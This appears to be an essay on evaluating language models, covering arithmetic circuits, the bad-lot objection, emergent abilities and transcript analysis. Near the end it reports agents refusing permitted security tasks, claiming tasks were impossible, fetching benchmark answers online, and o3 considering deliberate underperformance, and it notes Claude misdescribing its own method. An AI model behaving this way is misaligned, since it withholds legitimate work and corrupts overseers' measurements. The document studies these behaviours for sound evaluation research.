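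In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found a related division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds two numbers, one pathway estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a feature that acts like an entry in a look-up table promotes answers ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit can be enough to identify the sum, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. For 36 + 59, an estimated range of 88 to 97 would leave only 95.

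Anthropic reports that when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes a different method, the one taught in school of adding the units and carrying the 1. Its training data contain many explanations of that method, which is enough to explain why it gives one. An evaluator should therefore not treat such an explanation as evidence of how the model found the answer. In this case, Claude gave its answer without written working. When a model writes out its steps first, later tokens can depend on them, and an evaluator can test whether they do by altering a step. The mismatch also does not show that Claude cannot add. Rejecting its method just because people use another would be what *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* calls mechanistic chauvinism.

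### Heuristics or a general method

Other researchers have found something closer to a general method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer network that learned modular, or clock-face, addition. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, using several circles at once. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three ordinary, mid-sized language models arrange numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line. They propose that these models add in a similar way, by manipulating the helices of the two numbers to produce the helix of the sum.

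Kantamneni and Tegmark found this method in models including GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had described as using heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues thought an earlier account, based on circular features, was correct but incomplete.

A more recent paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, also supports the circular account. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) reports an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, each as a position on a circle. The number 17, for example, becomes 1, 2, 7 and 17. The module adds the remainders separately, so 6 + 8 gives 0 on the circle for 2 and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10. Goodfire suggests that the smaller circles help because the circle for 100 is too imprecise to separate 17 from 16 or 18 reliably. The model uses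 the same module for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February.

The heuristic and circular accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 4 counts as a separate heuristic on the first account and as part of a general method on the second. The use of one module for both numbers and months is evidence for the general method, because there would be no reason to expect this sharing if the model used a collection of rules tied to particular sums.

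In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether three Llama models use the same neurons when a calculation appears as symbols, Python code or a word problem. The models' accuracy at multiplication depended heavily on the format.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
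| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

A small set of neurons in Llama-3-8B was important for arithmetic whether a calculation was written in symbols, as code or as a word problem. The model got some calculations wrong in symbols but right in one of the other formats. For these, copying the neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

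Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activation states in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The transplant is less informative than the 97 percent suggests, because these late neurons help write the answer, so copying their activations from a correct attempt comes close to supplying the answer directly. The transplant does show that the model can produce the right answer through the same neurons in either format. The fault may lie earlier, perhaps in how the model processes the problem. A low score on one format would then be poor evidence that the model cannot do the arithmetic.

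The arithmetic studies are strong evidence that the models don't get correct answers mainly by memorising whole sums, since the important neurons respond to patterns shared by many sums. The studies also give little evidence that the models use the school method. The models seem to combine many partial calculations, but researchers still dispute how far these form a general method. The findings come from small or older models that answered without written working, mostly on numbers that fit in a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently, and a model that runs a program to add certainly does.

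An evaluator who knows the mechanism can also identify untested tasks that the model might fail. If a model estimated sums roughly and found the last digit separately, its errors should be most common where the estimate is too imprecise to determine the tens digit. Random testing could take a long time to reveal this weakness if such sums were rare.

### Partial coverage, stand-ins and human labels

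Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Nikankin and colleagues had much better coverage, but of a narrow task. They identified their circuit using only problems that the model solved, so its faithfulness of 0.96 on those problems does not explain the model's errors. When they looked at errors separately, they found that the failed problems matched more heuristics, on average, than the solved ones, but the heuristics gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

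Circuit tracing is also weaker evidence because it describes a simplified stand-in for the model. The replacement model used by Lindsey and colleagues copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, and it does not perfectly reproduce Claude's activations, so they add error terms that nobody can interpret. They therefore treat a trace as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in Claude itself, as they did with Texas and California. They label and group the features before measuring the effects, so they can't adjust the labels to fit the results. The way they intervene guarantees some agreement with the trace, so they give most weight to changes in Claude's final output.

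The choice of labels is harder to defend. Nikankin and colleagues created their categories by picking out activation patterns that people could recognise. They assigned a neuron to a category if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the expected pattern, using a threshold of 0.6. They acknowledge that this imposes human abstractions on the model. Naganna and colleagues reused the categories and the threshold, so their study does not test them independently. On average, only 31 percent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped considerably.

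Interventions are the best reply to these objections because changing a mechanism can show that an account of it is wrong. Switching off the neurons labelled as responding to results between 150 and 180 disproportionately hurt performance on problems with those results, which should not have happened if the neurons had nothing to do with them. But a strong intervention can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Goodfire changed Llama's answers about months by increasing the circular signals to many times their natural size, and calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

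An intervention also cannot distinguish between two mechanisms if it would have the same effect on both. Switching off neurons that respond to a remainder of 4 after division by 10 should make the model worse at sums ending in 4, whether those neurons are separate heuristics or part of a general method. Moving the signal to another position on the circle would be a better test. If the model uses the general method, its answer should move by the corresponding amount for both numbers and months, a regular change that unrelated heuristics would give us no reason to expect.

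## When the true explanation is not on the list

Interventions inside a model, like tests of its behaviour, can only compare explanations that somebody has proposed. In the word-problem example, the researcher gave three explanations equal priors, saw the model solve 14 of 20 new problems, and calculated an 80 percent probability that it relied on keywords. That calculation assumed one of the three explanations was true. If the model was doing something she had not thought of, the 80 percent only measures how one wrong explanation compares with two others.

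### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), turned this worry into an argument against inference to the best explanation:

1. The rule selects the best of the explanations that people have actually proposed. Nobody can compare these with explanations that no one has proposed.
2. Believing an explanation means, at the least, thinking it more likely to be true than false.
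3. The best explanation in a set is more likely to be true than false only if the set is more likely than not to contain the truth.
4. Comparing the members of the set with each other gives no reason to think that the truth is among them.
5. Anyone who believes the best explanation is therefore relying on a prior belief about the set, which the comparison did not supply.

A *bad lot* is a set of explanations that does not contain the true one. The third step sets only a minimum. If q is the probability, given the score, that the researcher's list contains the true explanation, then the probability that the model relies on keywords is 0.80 × q, which exceeds 50 percent only if q is above 62.5 percent.

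One reply Van Fraassen anticipated is that people have a natural gift for thinking of the right explanations. He answered that evolution rewards traits that helped in the past, which does not make our new theories likely to be true. Another is that scientists have to choose from the theories they have. He answered that circumstances can force people to act but not to believe. A walker who will almost certainly die of cold if she stays on a mountain may jump a crevasse even though she expects to fall.

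Defenders can also fall back on the claim that a theory is likely to be true if it explains the evidence well. Van Fraassen answered that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence just as well. Most of them must be false, because they contradict each other, and we have no reason to think our own theory is an exception. He admitted that he thought he knew what was wrong with this argument, but held that it still worked against people who accept the rule. The argument's weakest step seems to be treating the favoured theory as a random member of the group, since that theory may already have passed tests that most of its rivals would have failed.

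He concluded that it could be rational to believe something because it explains the evidence well, but irrational to adopt a rule of always doing so.

### Unconceived alternatives

The possibility of a bad lot is not very troubling by itself, because any inference that goes beyond the evidence can fail. The philosopher Kyle Stanford made the objection more serious by arguing from history that scientists have often chosen from a bad lot without knowing it. He called the theories they missed *unconceived alternatives*. Dellsén's *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (2024) gives the example of heredity. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different false theory of how parents pass on their traits. The chromosome theory arguably explains the facts better than all three, but nobody formulated it until the early twentieth century.

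*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case involving the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or its training to predict the next word, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without any such change, though only the version with 540 billion parameters succeeded, after the 62-billion-parameter version had failed. The developers' remedy might also have worked, but GPT-3's failure did not show that its basic design was unsuitable for the task.

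We can't use historical examples like these to estimate how often lists are incomplete, because philosophers choose them for being cases where the right explanation was missing. Astronomers did think of the right explanation for the orbit of Uranus, for example. But evaluators have particular reason to worry, because people have studied language models for only a few years. Even in Burden and colleagues' experiment, where one team had designed the artificial agents, the other team's analysis left out the trick that some of the agents were using.

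### A fourth explanation for the word problems

The researcher could have noticed a warning sign in her result. If the model relied on keywords, she should have expected 10 successes, and the probability of 14 or more was only about 6 percent. This does not refute the explanation, since about one in 17 models that relied on keywords would score at least that well. But none of her other explanations fit the result any better.

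She thinks of a fourth explanation. The model may have a real method that unfamiliar wording often disrupts, so it solves 70 percent of new problems. Under this explanation, the likelihood of 14 successes is 0.192. If she gives all four explanations equal priors, the posterior probabilities change considerably.

| Candidate explanation | Expected successes out of 20 | Chance of a score at least as far from expectation, in the same direction | Posterior |
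|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 18 | 1.1% | 4% |
| Memorised answers | 6 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Reliance on keywords | 10 | 6% | 16% |
| Method disrupted by unfamiliar wording | 14 | Score equals expectation | 81% |

The evidence is the same, but the probability that the model relies on keywords has fallen from 80 to 16 percent. Her expectations for untested tasks change too. A model that relies on keywords should fail on any problem where "altogether" is misleading, but a model with a disrupted method should be able to solve it if the wording is otherwise familiar.

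The fourth explanation fits so well partly because she thought of it after seeing the score. A fixed success rate of 70 percent makes 14 out of 20 more likely than any other fixed rate does, and she could have chosen a rate to fit any other score equally well. If she thinks the explanation was less than about a fifth as probable as reliance on keywords before she saw the score, reliance on keywords is still more probable. She should also test the explanation independently by rewriting the same problems in a familiar style. If wording is the problem, the model should then solve about 90 percent of them.

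### The catch-all hypothesis

A researcher can ensure that a list of explanations includes a true one by adding the *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the others is true. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the catch-all is so vague that it is usually unclear what it predicts. For example, if physicists add "neither of these" to Einstein's special relativity and its older rival, the æther theory, they get no new prediction to test.

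In the word-problem example, the catch-all's likelihood is the average likelihood of all the explanations the researcher has not thought of, weighted by their probabilities. She cannot calculate this average, but she can see how much it matters. Suppose she goes back to her original three explanations, gives the catch-all a prior of 20 percent and splits the rest equally among the three, so that each gets 26.7 percent.

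| Likelihood of 14 successes under the catch-all | Posterior for keywords | Posterior for the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.048 (all scores from 0 to 20 equally likely) | 45% | 44% |
| 0.192 (the best fit for any fixed success rate) | 19% | 76% |

Given the score, the probability of keywords could therefore be anywhere from about 19 to 80 percent, depending on a number she doesn't know. A likelihood of 0.192 is not a strict maximum, because an explanation that predicted exactly which problems the model would solve could give the result a likelihood close to 1. If the whole catch-all did so, the probability of keywords would fall to about 5 percent.

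The original calculation in effect gave the catch-all a prior of zero. Any other prior is partly a guess, but it lets the researcher report how much her conclusion depends on the list being complete. She needs more evidence only if her decision would change within the range, for example if she would allow the model to mark homework at 19 percent but not at 80 percent.

### Confident answers from wrong models

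More data of the same kind can make the problem worse. Suppose the fourth explanation is true but the researcher never thinks of it, and the model solves 140 of the 200 problems she sets. This result is about 1.6 million times as probable if the model relies on keywords as if it has an undisturbed general method. Applying Bayes' rule would make her almost certain that the model relies on keywords, even though a model that did so would have less than a 1 in 100 million chance of solving 140 or more.

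This happens because the posteriors for the listed explanations have to add up to 100 percent. When all of the explanations fit badly, almost all of the probability goes to the one that fits least badly, and small details can determine which one that is. If the model had solved 152 of the 200 problems, the same calculation would have favoured a general method by about 180,000 to 1. A difference of six percentage points would have made her almost certain of a different wrong explanation.

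A *predictive check* tests each explanation separately. The evaluator assumes the explanation is true, works out what results it would usually produce, and sees whether the actual result is among them. The 6 percent figure for keywords came from such a check. For complicated statistical models, evaluators can simulate thousands of sets of results from the fitted model and compare them with the real results. Someone using METR's time-horizon curves, for example, could check whether a fitted curve predicts as many failures on very short tasks as the system had.

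A check can use which problems the model solved as well as how many. A model that relies on keywords should solve nearly all the problems whose cue words are helpful and hardly any of the others. If its 14 successes were spread evenly over both kinds, that would be strong evidence against the keyword explanation, even though the total is consistent with it.

Passing a check is weak evidence for an explanation that was adjusted to fit the same data. The fourth explanation was certain to pass a check on the total, because the researcher chose its success rate to match. Failing a check shows that something is wrong with the explanation or with the assumptions about the test, but does not identify a replacement. With enough data, nearly every simplified model will fail some check, so evaluators must also judge whether the misfit is large enough to affect their conclusion.

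### Replies to van Fraassen

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, distinguishes replies that defend inference to the best explanation as it stands from those that change it.

Peter Lipton defended inference to the best explanation by appealing to background knowledge. He argued that scientists need mostly true background theories to rank explanations reliably. They must have thought of those theories earlier and ranked them above their rivals, so people who are good at ranking explanations must also be good at thinking of true ones. Dellsén objects that a ranking can be reliable relative to false background theories, just as a logician can reason validly from false premises. For example, geologists in the early twentieth century wrongly rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because accepted physical theories implied that continents could not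 move so fast, though their ranking was sensible given what they believed.

Evaluators have good background knowledge about some parts of a test, such as how a tokeniser divides words or where an output limit cuts off an answer. They know much less about the strategies a model may have learned. Lipton's reply therefore gives them some confidence in their lists of auxiliary factors, but little in their lists of possible mechanisms.

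Another defence is that the objection applies to other kinds of inference too. Deduction also leads to false conclusions when the premises are false, and nobody considers that a flaw in deduction. Inference to the best explanation is only meant to choose from a list, so a list without the true explanation is not a flaw in the rule. This defence is fair, but it does not help the researcher, who wants to know how probable it is that her model relies on keywords.

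The most cautious change is to weaken the conclusion. Dellsén has argued that scientists can often conclude only that a theory is more likely to be true than its available rivals, and that this is usually enough reason to adopt it as a working hypothesis. It is also enough for an evaluator deciding which test to run next. But Dellsén points out that climate policy relies on the theory of man-made warming being very probably true, not just better than the known alternatives. A claim that a model is safe to release needs to meet a similar standard.

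Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is "good enough". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no criterion for this. Dellsén adds that scientists who accepted theories we now reject must have thought them good enough at the time. An evaluator could use a predictive check as the criterion, but setting a threshold does not remove the difficulty. If an explanation had to give a probability of at least 5 percent to a result as extreme as the observed one or more so, the keyword explanation would narrowly pass.

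Other proposals delay the inference. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows it only to someone who has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, a condition usually met late in an inquiry. Dellsén describes a gradual process of *explanatory consolidation*, in which a theory earns acceptance as it keeps explaining new evidence and repeated attempts to find a better rival fail.

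Both kinds of information can change the odds substantially. Suppose the researcher sets 20 problems with misleading cue words. If the model relies on keywords, it should solve about two, and it solves exactly two. The probability of that result is 0.29 under the keyword explanation but 0.048 under a catch-all that treats every score as equally likely, so the odds of keywords against the catch-all improve sixfold. A failed search for a better explanation is some evidence that none exists, just as a failed attempt to elicit an ability is some evidence that the model lacks it. If the researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a better explanation exists, and a serious search would find it 60 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 29 percent.

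This reply seems the most useful for AI evaluation because it recommends specific work, but that work is harder to do here than in most sciences. Biologists had decades to improve their theories of heredity, and heredity did not change in the meantime. AI developers replace their models every few months, and an explanation that has passed many tests on one model may not hold for the next. The 60 percent figure is also a guess, and researchers who share the same assumptions are likely to overlook the same explanations.

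### Abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly

A list of explanations can be incomplete even when two careful groups contribute to it, as happened in a dispute about how language models gain abilities as they grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of *emergent abilities*, their term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA showed a similar jump at 68 billion. Nobody could have predicted these jumps from the trend in smaller models, which raised the possibility that a future model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

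Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. A test that gives credit only for completely correct answers may not show steady improvement in parts of the answer. They found that small models were assigning higher probabilities to the right answers on six of the tasks while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because multiple-choice tasks, which have no partly correct answers, showed jumps too.

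Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the choice of metric could explain the jumps almost entirely. They assumed that a model's average loss per token, a measure of its prediction error, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N increases:

loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is p^L. The following figures are for a five-digit answer, assuming each digit is one token.

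| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect. A model gets no credit until the right option has the highest probability, so a slow rise in that probability can produce a sudden change in the score.

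Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used far more test problems, they found that even the small models got some answers completely right. In BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This would be weaker evidence if those were simply the most common metrics, but LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks also disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities directly.

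The paper concluded that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* and said the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

One later result supported the metric explanation. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems that took several steps. Final scores were near zero for models below a certain amount of training and rose sharply above it. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' scores on every step except the last. On some of the problems, the last step was simple division, so the paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

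Other researchers questioned what the dispute was about. If a user needs the whole sum to be right, the share of fully correct answers is the relevant measure, even if accuracy on individual digits improves smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses Du and colleagues' proposal to define emergence by a model's training loss instead of its size. It also reports Lu and colleagues' argument that the supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt. Loss is also an imperfect guide. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on later tasks.

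*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) then offered an explanation that was on neither of the original lists. Before training, a developer sets a model's parameters to random values. The paper compared models of the same size that started from different random values, and found that on some tasks the models either did well or failed, with few in between. The probability of doing well rose gradually with size. Suppose that probability is 10, 35, 65 and 90 percent at four successive sizes. If someone trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a sudden jump with scale.

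On this account, the chance that training succeeds rises smoothly with model size, but each model can still differ sharply from the next. Schaeffer and colleagues had only one GPT-3 model of each size, so they could not have discovered this by changing the metric.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, and the others learned it at very different points in training.

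The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the single correct next token. This measure is continuous and covers only one token, so neither a strict pass mark nor errors compounding across tokens can create a jump. The probability still stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved version of the model and the next. At the same point, some attention heads began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. Copying the new attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the later performance. The researchers had chosen those heads for their effect, but the result shows that the main obstacle was learning which earlier tokens to attend to.

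These experiments are strong evidence that some abilities appear suddenly within a training run, contrary to the broadest version of the metric explanation. They don't support the original account either, because the timing varied between runs and the ability did not appear at a fixed model size. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, far fewer than the GPT-3 models that could do arithmetic, so it is unclear whether random variation contributed to the jumps reported in 2022.

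By 2026, textbooks were treating the suddenness of emergence as an open question. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone who sees a jump switch to a continuous score, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples and look for signs of gradual progress inside the model.

The correct explanation affects how well someone can predict a dangerous ability. If the jump comes from the metric, testing smaller models with a finer measure should give some warning. If chance in training matters, a smaller model may show no sign of an ability that another model of the same size would have acquired. Repeated training runs could reveal this, but they are far too expensive to do routinely for the largest models.

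## Designing evaluations that bring in new explanations

Researchers discovered the role of chance in emergent abilities by training several models of each size, which varied a condition that earlier comparisons had held fixed. Changing a condition that nobody thought important is an old way to find a missing explanation. A famous example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until he was tested by questioners who didn't know the answers.

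### Clever Hans

In Germany in 1904, admirers hailed a horse called Clever Hans as "the first thinking animal". Hans did arithmetic, read clocks, recognised playing cards and identified the composers of pieces of music, tapping a hoof to give his answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 lecture. Observers first suspected a hoax in which the trainer gave Hans the answers. But Hans could perform without his trainer, and a German board that studied him that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. Because people had considered only two explanations, ruling out the hoax seemed to prove that Hans could think.

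The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found a third explanation in 1907. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner's face. Hans answered correctly only when both were true. Pfungst concluded that Hans stopped tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these changes unconsciously, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

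If Hans could calculate, what the questioner knew should not have mattered. So when he failed with questioners who didn't know the answer, even someone who had never thought of facial expressions could have inferred that he was somehow getting his answers from the questioner. Hiding the questioner's face then showed that he was relying on facial expressions.

Evaluators can do the same by listing conditions that should make no difference to a system that has the ability, then changing them one at a time. For an AI agent, one such condition is whether it can find the answers online. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents found solutions to security puzzles in blog posts or went to the benchmark's own dataset. Blocking those pages should not affect an agent that can do the tasks itself.

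Each change to the test conditions requires another round of testing, and ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, so evaluators can't try them all. The method fails if evaluators never vary the condition that matters. Sending Hans's trainer away was a sensible control, but the horse could still pick up cues from the remaining questioners if they knew the answers.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

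In 1890, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that scientists grow fond of their first explanation and begin to look for evidence that supports it. His remedy, the method of *multiple working hypotheses*, was to develop every reasonable explanation from the start so that none becomes the favourite. In 1964, the physicist John Platt turned this into a procedure he called *strong inference*. A scientist writes down several hypotheses, designs and runs an experiment in which every possible result would rule out at least one of them, and repeats the process with finer versions of the hypotheses that survive.

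Writing down predictions in advance helps an evaluator choose between the listed explanations and makes it harder to overlook a result that doesn't fit any of them. In the word-problem example, the predictions from the three original explanations were 18, 6 and 10 successes out of 20. If the researcher hadn't written those figures down, she might have decided that the score of 14 was roughly what she expected from a model with a general method.

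Results on which all the explanations agree are also worth re-examining. All three predict success on the published collection, with the eight failures there due to chance. If those eight problems have something in common, that may suggest a fourth explanation.

*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how varied a set of hypotheses is by how their predictions differ. In one of its examples, an unknown rule turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. The rule might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself or always give 1. Trying 12 would separate the first hypothesis from the other two, because reversing the digits gives 21 rather than 1. Trying 0 would separate the other two, because 0 cannot be divided by itself.

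An evaluator could ask language models to propose rival explanations, but the results in *GEAR* give reason not to rely on them. Nine models produced 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 puzzles. Only about 20 percent of the hypotheses from models with around 70 billion parameters fitted the examples, and larger models did not necessarily produce more varied hypotheses. Those models are now old. Explanations of how a language model behaves are much harder to check than puzzles with exact outputs, so a person would need to compare each suggestion with the existing results.

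Strong inference also fails if the true explanation was never on the list, which seems to be what misled the board that studied Hans.

### Lessons from research on infants

Mitchell thinks AI evaluation should borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. She recommends that researchers watch for their tendency to see human traits in a system, design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour, vary the test items, and investigate mechanisms. She also recommends that they separate competence from performance, analyse errors, and publish negative results. She considers the controls perhaps the most important of these and says AI researchers largely ignore them.

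Her main example is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a second puppet pushed it up, and in another a third puppet pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the babies these two puppets, nearly all reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. They had already tested some rival explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

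In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber in the original study bounced at the top in the helping scene but never bounced in the hindering scene. They restaged the scenes and varied the bouncing. The babies tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and their choices split evenly when the climber bounced in both scenes. Hamlin, the first author of the 2007 study, replied in 2015 that subtle differences in the new scenes might have kept the babies from seeing that the climber had a goal.

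Scarf and colleagues found their explanation by looking closely at what the babies had seen. Evaluators can do the same by reading the exact text that a model receives, including anything the harness adds. For example, the error messages in *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful tasks, included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to a model that it was being tested. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers discovered this only later.

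Thirty-seven laboratories repeated the original infant experiment in 2024 with many more babies and found no significant preference for the helper. The two sides of the dispute may have spent years explaining an effect that was much weaker than it first appeared, or absent. An evaluator should check that a surprising score can be repeated before searching for new explanations of it.

Mitchell's group applied her advice about mechanisms to ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve the puzzles and state the rule. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the models.

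The other rules suggested explanations that the score alone could not. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini's rule used numerical properties of those digits, though the designers had meant the digits to be arbitrary.

Someone has to read and classify every stated rule, and a model may state a rule it did not use, as Claude did when it described its method of addition. In Mitchell's study, the stated rules almost always matched the grids that the models produced, even when the grids were wrong. This is evidence that the models used the rules they stated, but does not prove it. Assigning the digits to different colours would test this directly, since a model that relies on the digits' numerical properties should then give different answers.

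### The items behind the total

The researcher with the word problems could find a new explanation in the data she already has. When she reads the six problems the model failed, she notices that five contain an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the price of something nobody buys. She then checks all 20 problems and finds that the model solved 11 of the 12 without an irrelevant sentence, but only 3 of the 8 with one.

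This suggests a fifth explanation, that the model has a general method but irrelevant information distracts it. The table gives the probability of the exact breakdown under each explanation.

| Candidate explanation | Success without an irrelevant sentence | Success with one | Likelihood of the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0002 |
| Memorised answers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.000004 |
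| Reliance on keywords | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| Method disrupted by unfamiliar wording | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0033 |
| Method distracted by irrelevant information | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1049 |

The fourth explanation fits the total of 14 better than any of the original three. But it predicts the same success rate for both kinds of problem, so the breakdown is about 32 times as probable if irrelevant information distracts the model as it is under the fourth explanation. The researcher also chose 0.4 after seeing the results, which makes the fit look better than it should.

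Breaking down a score takes little work if the evaluator has kept the individual results. Mitchell gives an example in which doing so revealed a cause specific to language models. GPT-4 made more mistakes on tasks whose correct answers were unlikely strings of text than on equivalent tasks with more likely answers, which the researchers traced to its training in predicting the next token. The method usually fails because small groups of items differ by chance. It also misses patterns in features that nobody notices.

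### Reading transcripts

When an agent works on a task for hours, the final pass or fail leaves out most of what happened. The *transcript*, or log, records the instructions, the agent's messages, its actions and their results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models, an average of ten attempts per agent at each task. Many transcripts were as long as a novel.

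The transcripts showed several reasons for failure that had little to do with skill at hacking. One agent refused to comply in 10 percent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30 percent. Several agents readily gave up on difficult tasks, and in around 30 percent of their messages they claimed, in effect, that the task was impossible with the information provided. The instructions required a tool call on every turn, but two agents made one on fewer than half of their turns.

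Nobody can read thousands of novel-length transcripts, so Dubois and colleagues, from the Institute, METR and other organisations, recommend reading a sample and then automating the search. They suggest including successes that took suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have used a shortcut, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. The reader turns any pattern they find into a *scanner*, a program (often a language model) that searches every transcript for it. They then compare the scanner's output with human labels.

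Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. Scores were lower than they expected, and in some of the transcripts they read, the agent refused to take steps it called "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrased them in different ways, so the researchers had a language model sort whole transcripts by degree of refusal. While checking its labels, they found that some agents had abandoned the task and blamed the puzzle or the computer environment, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal.

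They also suggest giving a scanner an "other" category and asking it to explain each use. This category is a practical version of the catch-all hypothesis. It can collect examples that fit none of the listed explanations, though it cannot predict a score.

Kirgis and colleagues provide evidence that reading transcripts can substantially change a result. They examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. One of its measures counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would meet this standard only 33 percent of the time. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate the performance of leading agents on this measure by nearly 50 percent.

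Transcripts can also distinguish cases that have the same outcome. During one test, o3's written reasoning showed that it considered underperforming on purpose before giving an honest answer. Its score would have been the same if it had never considered doing so.

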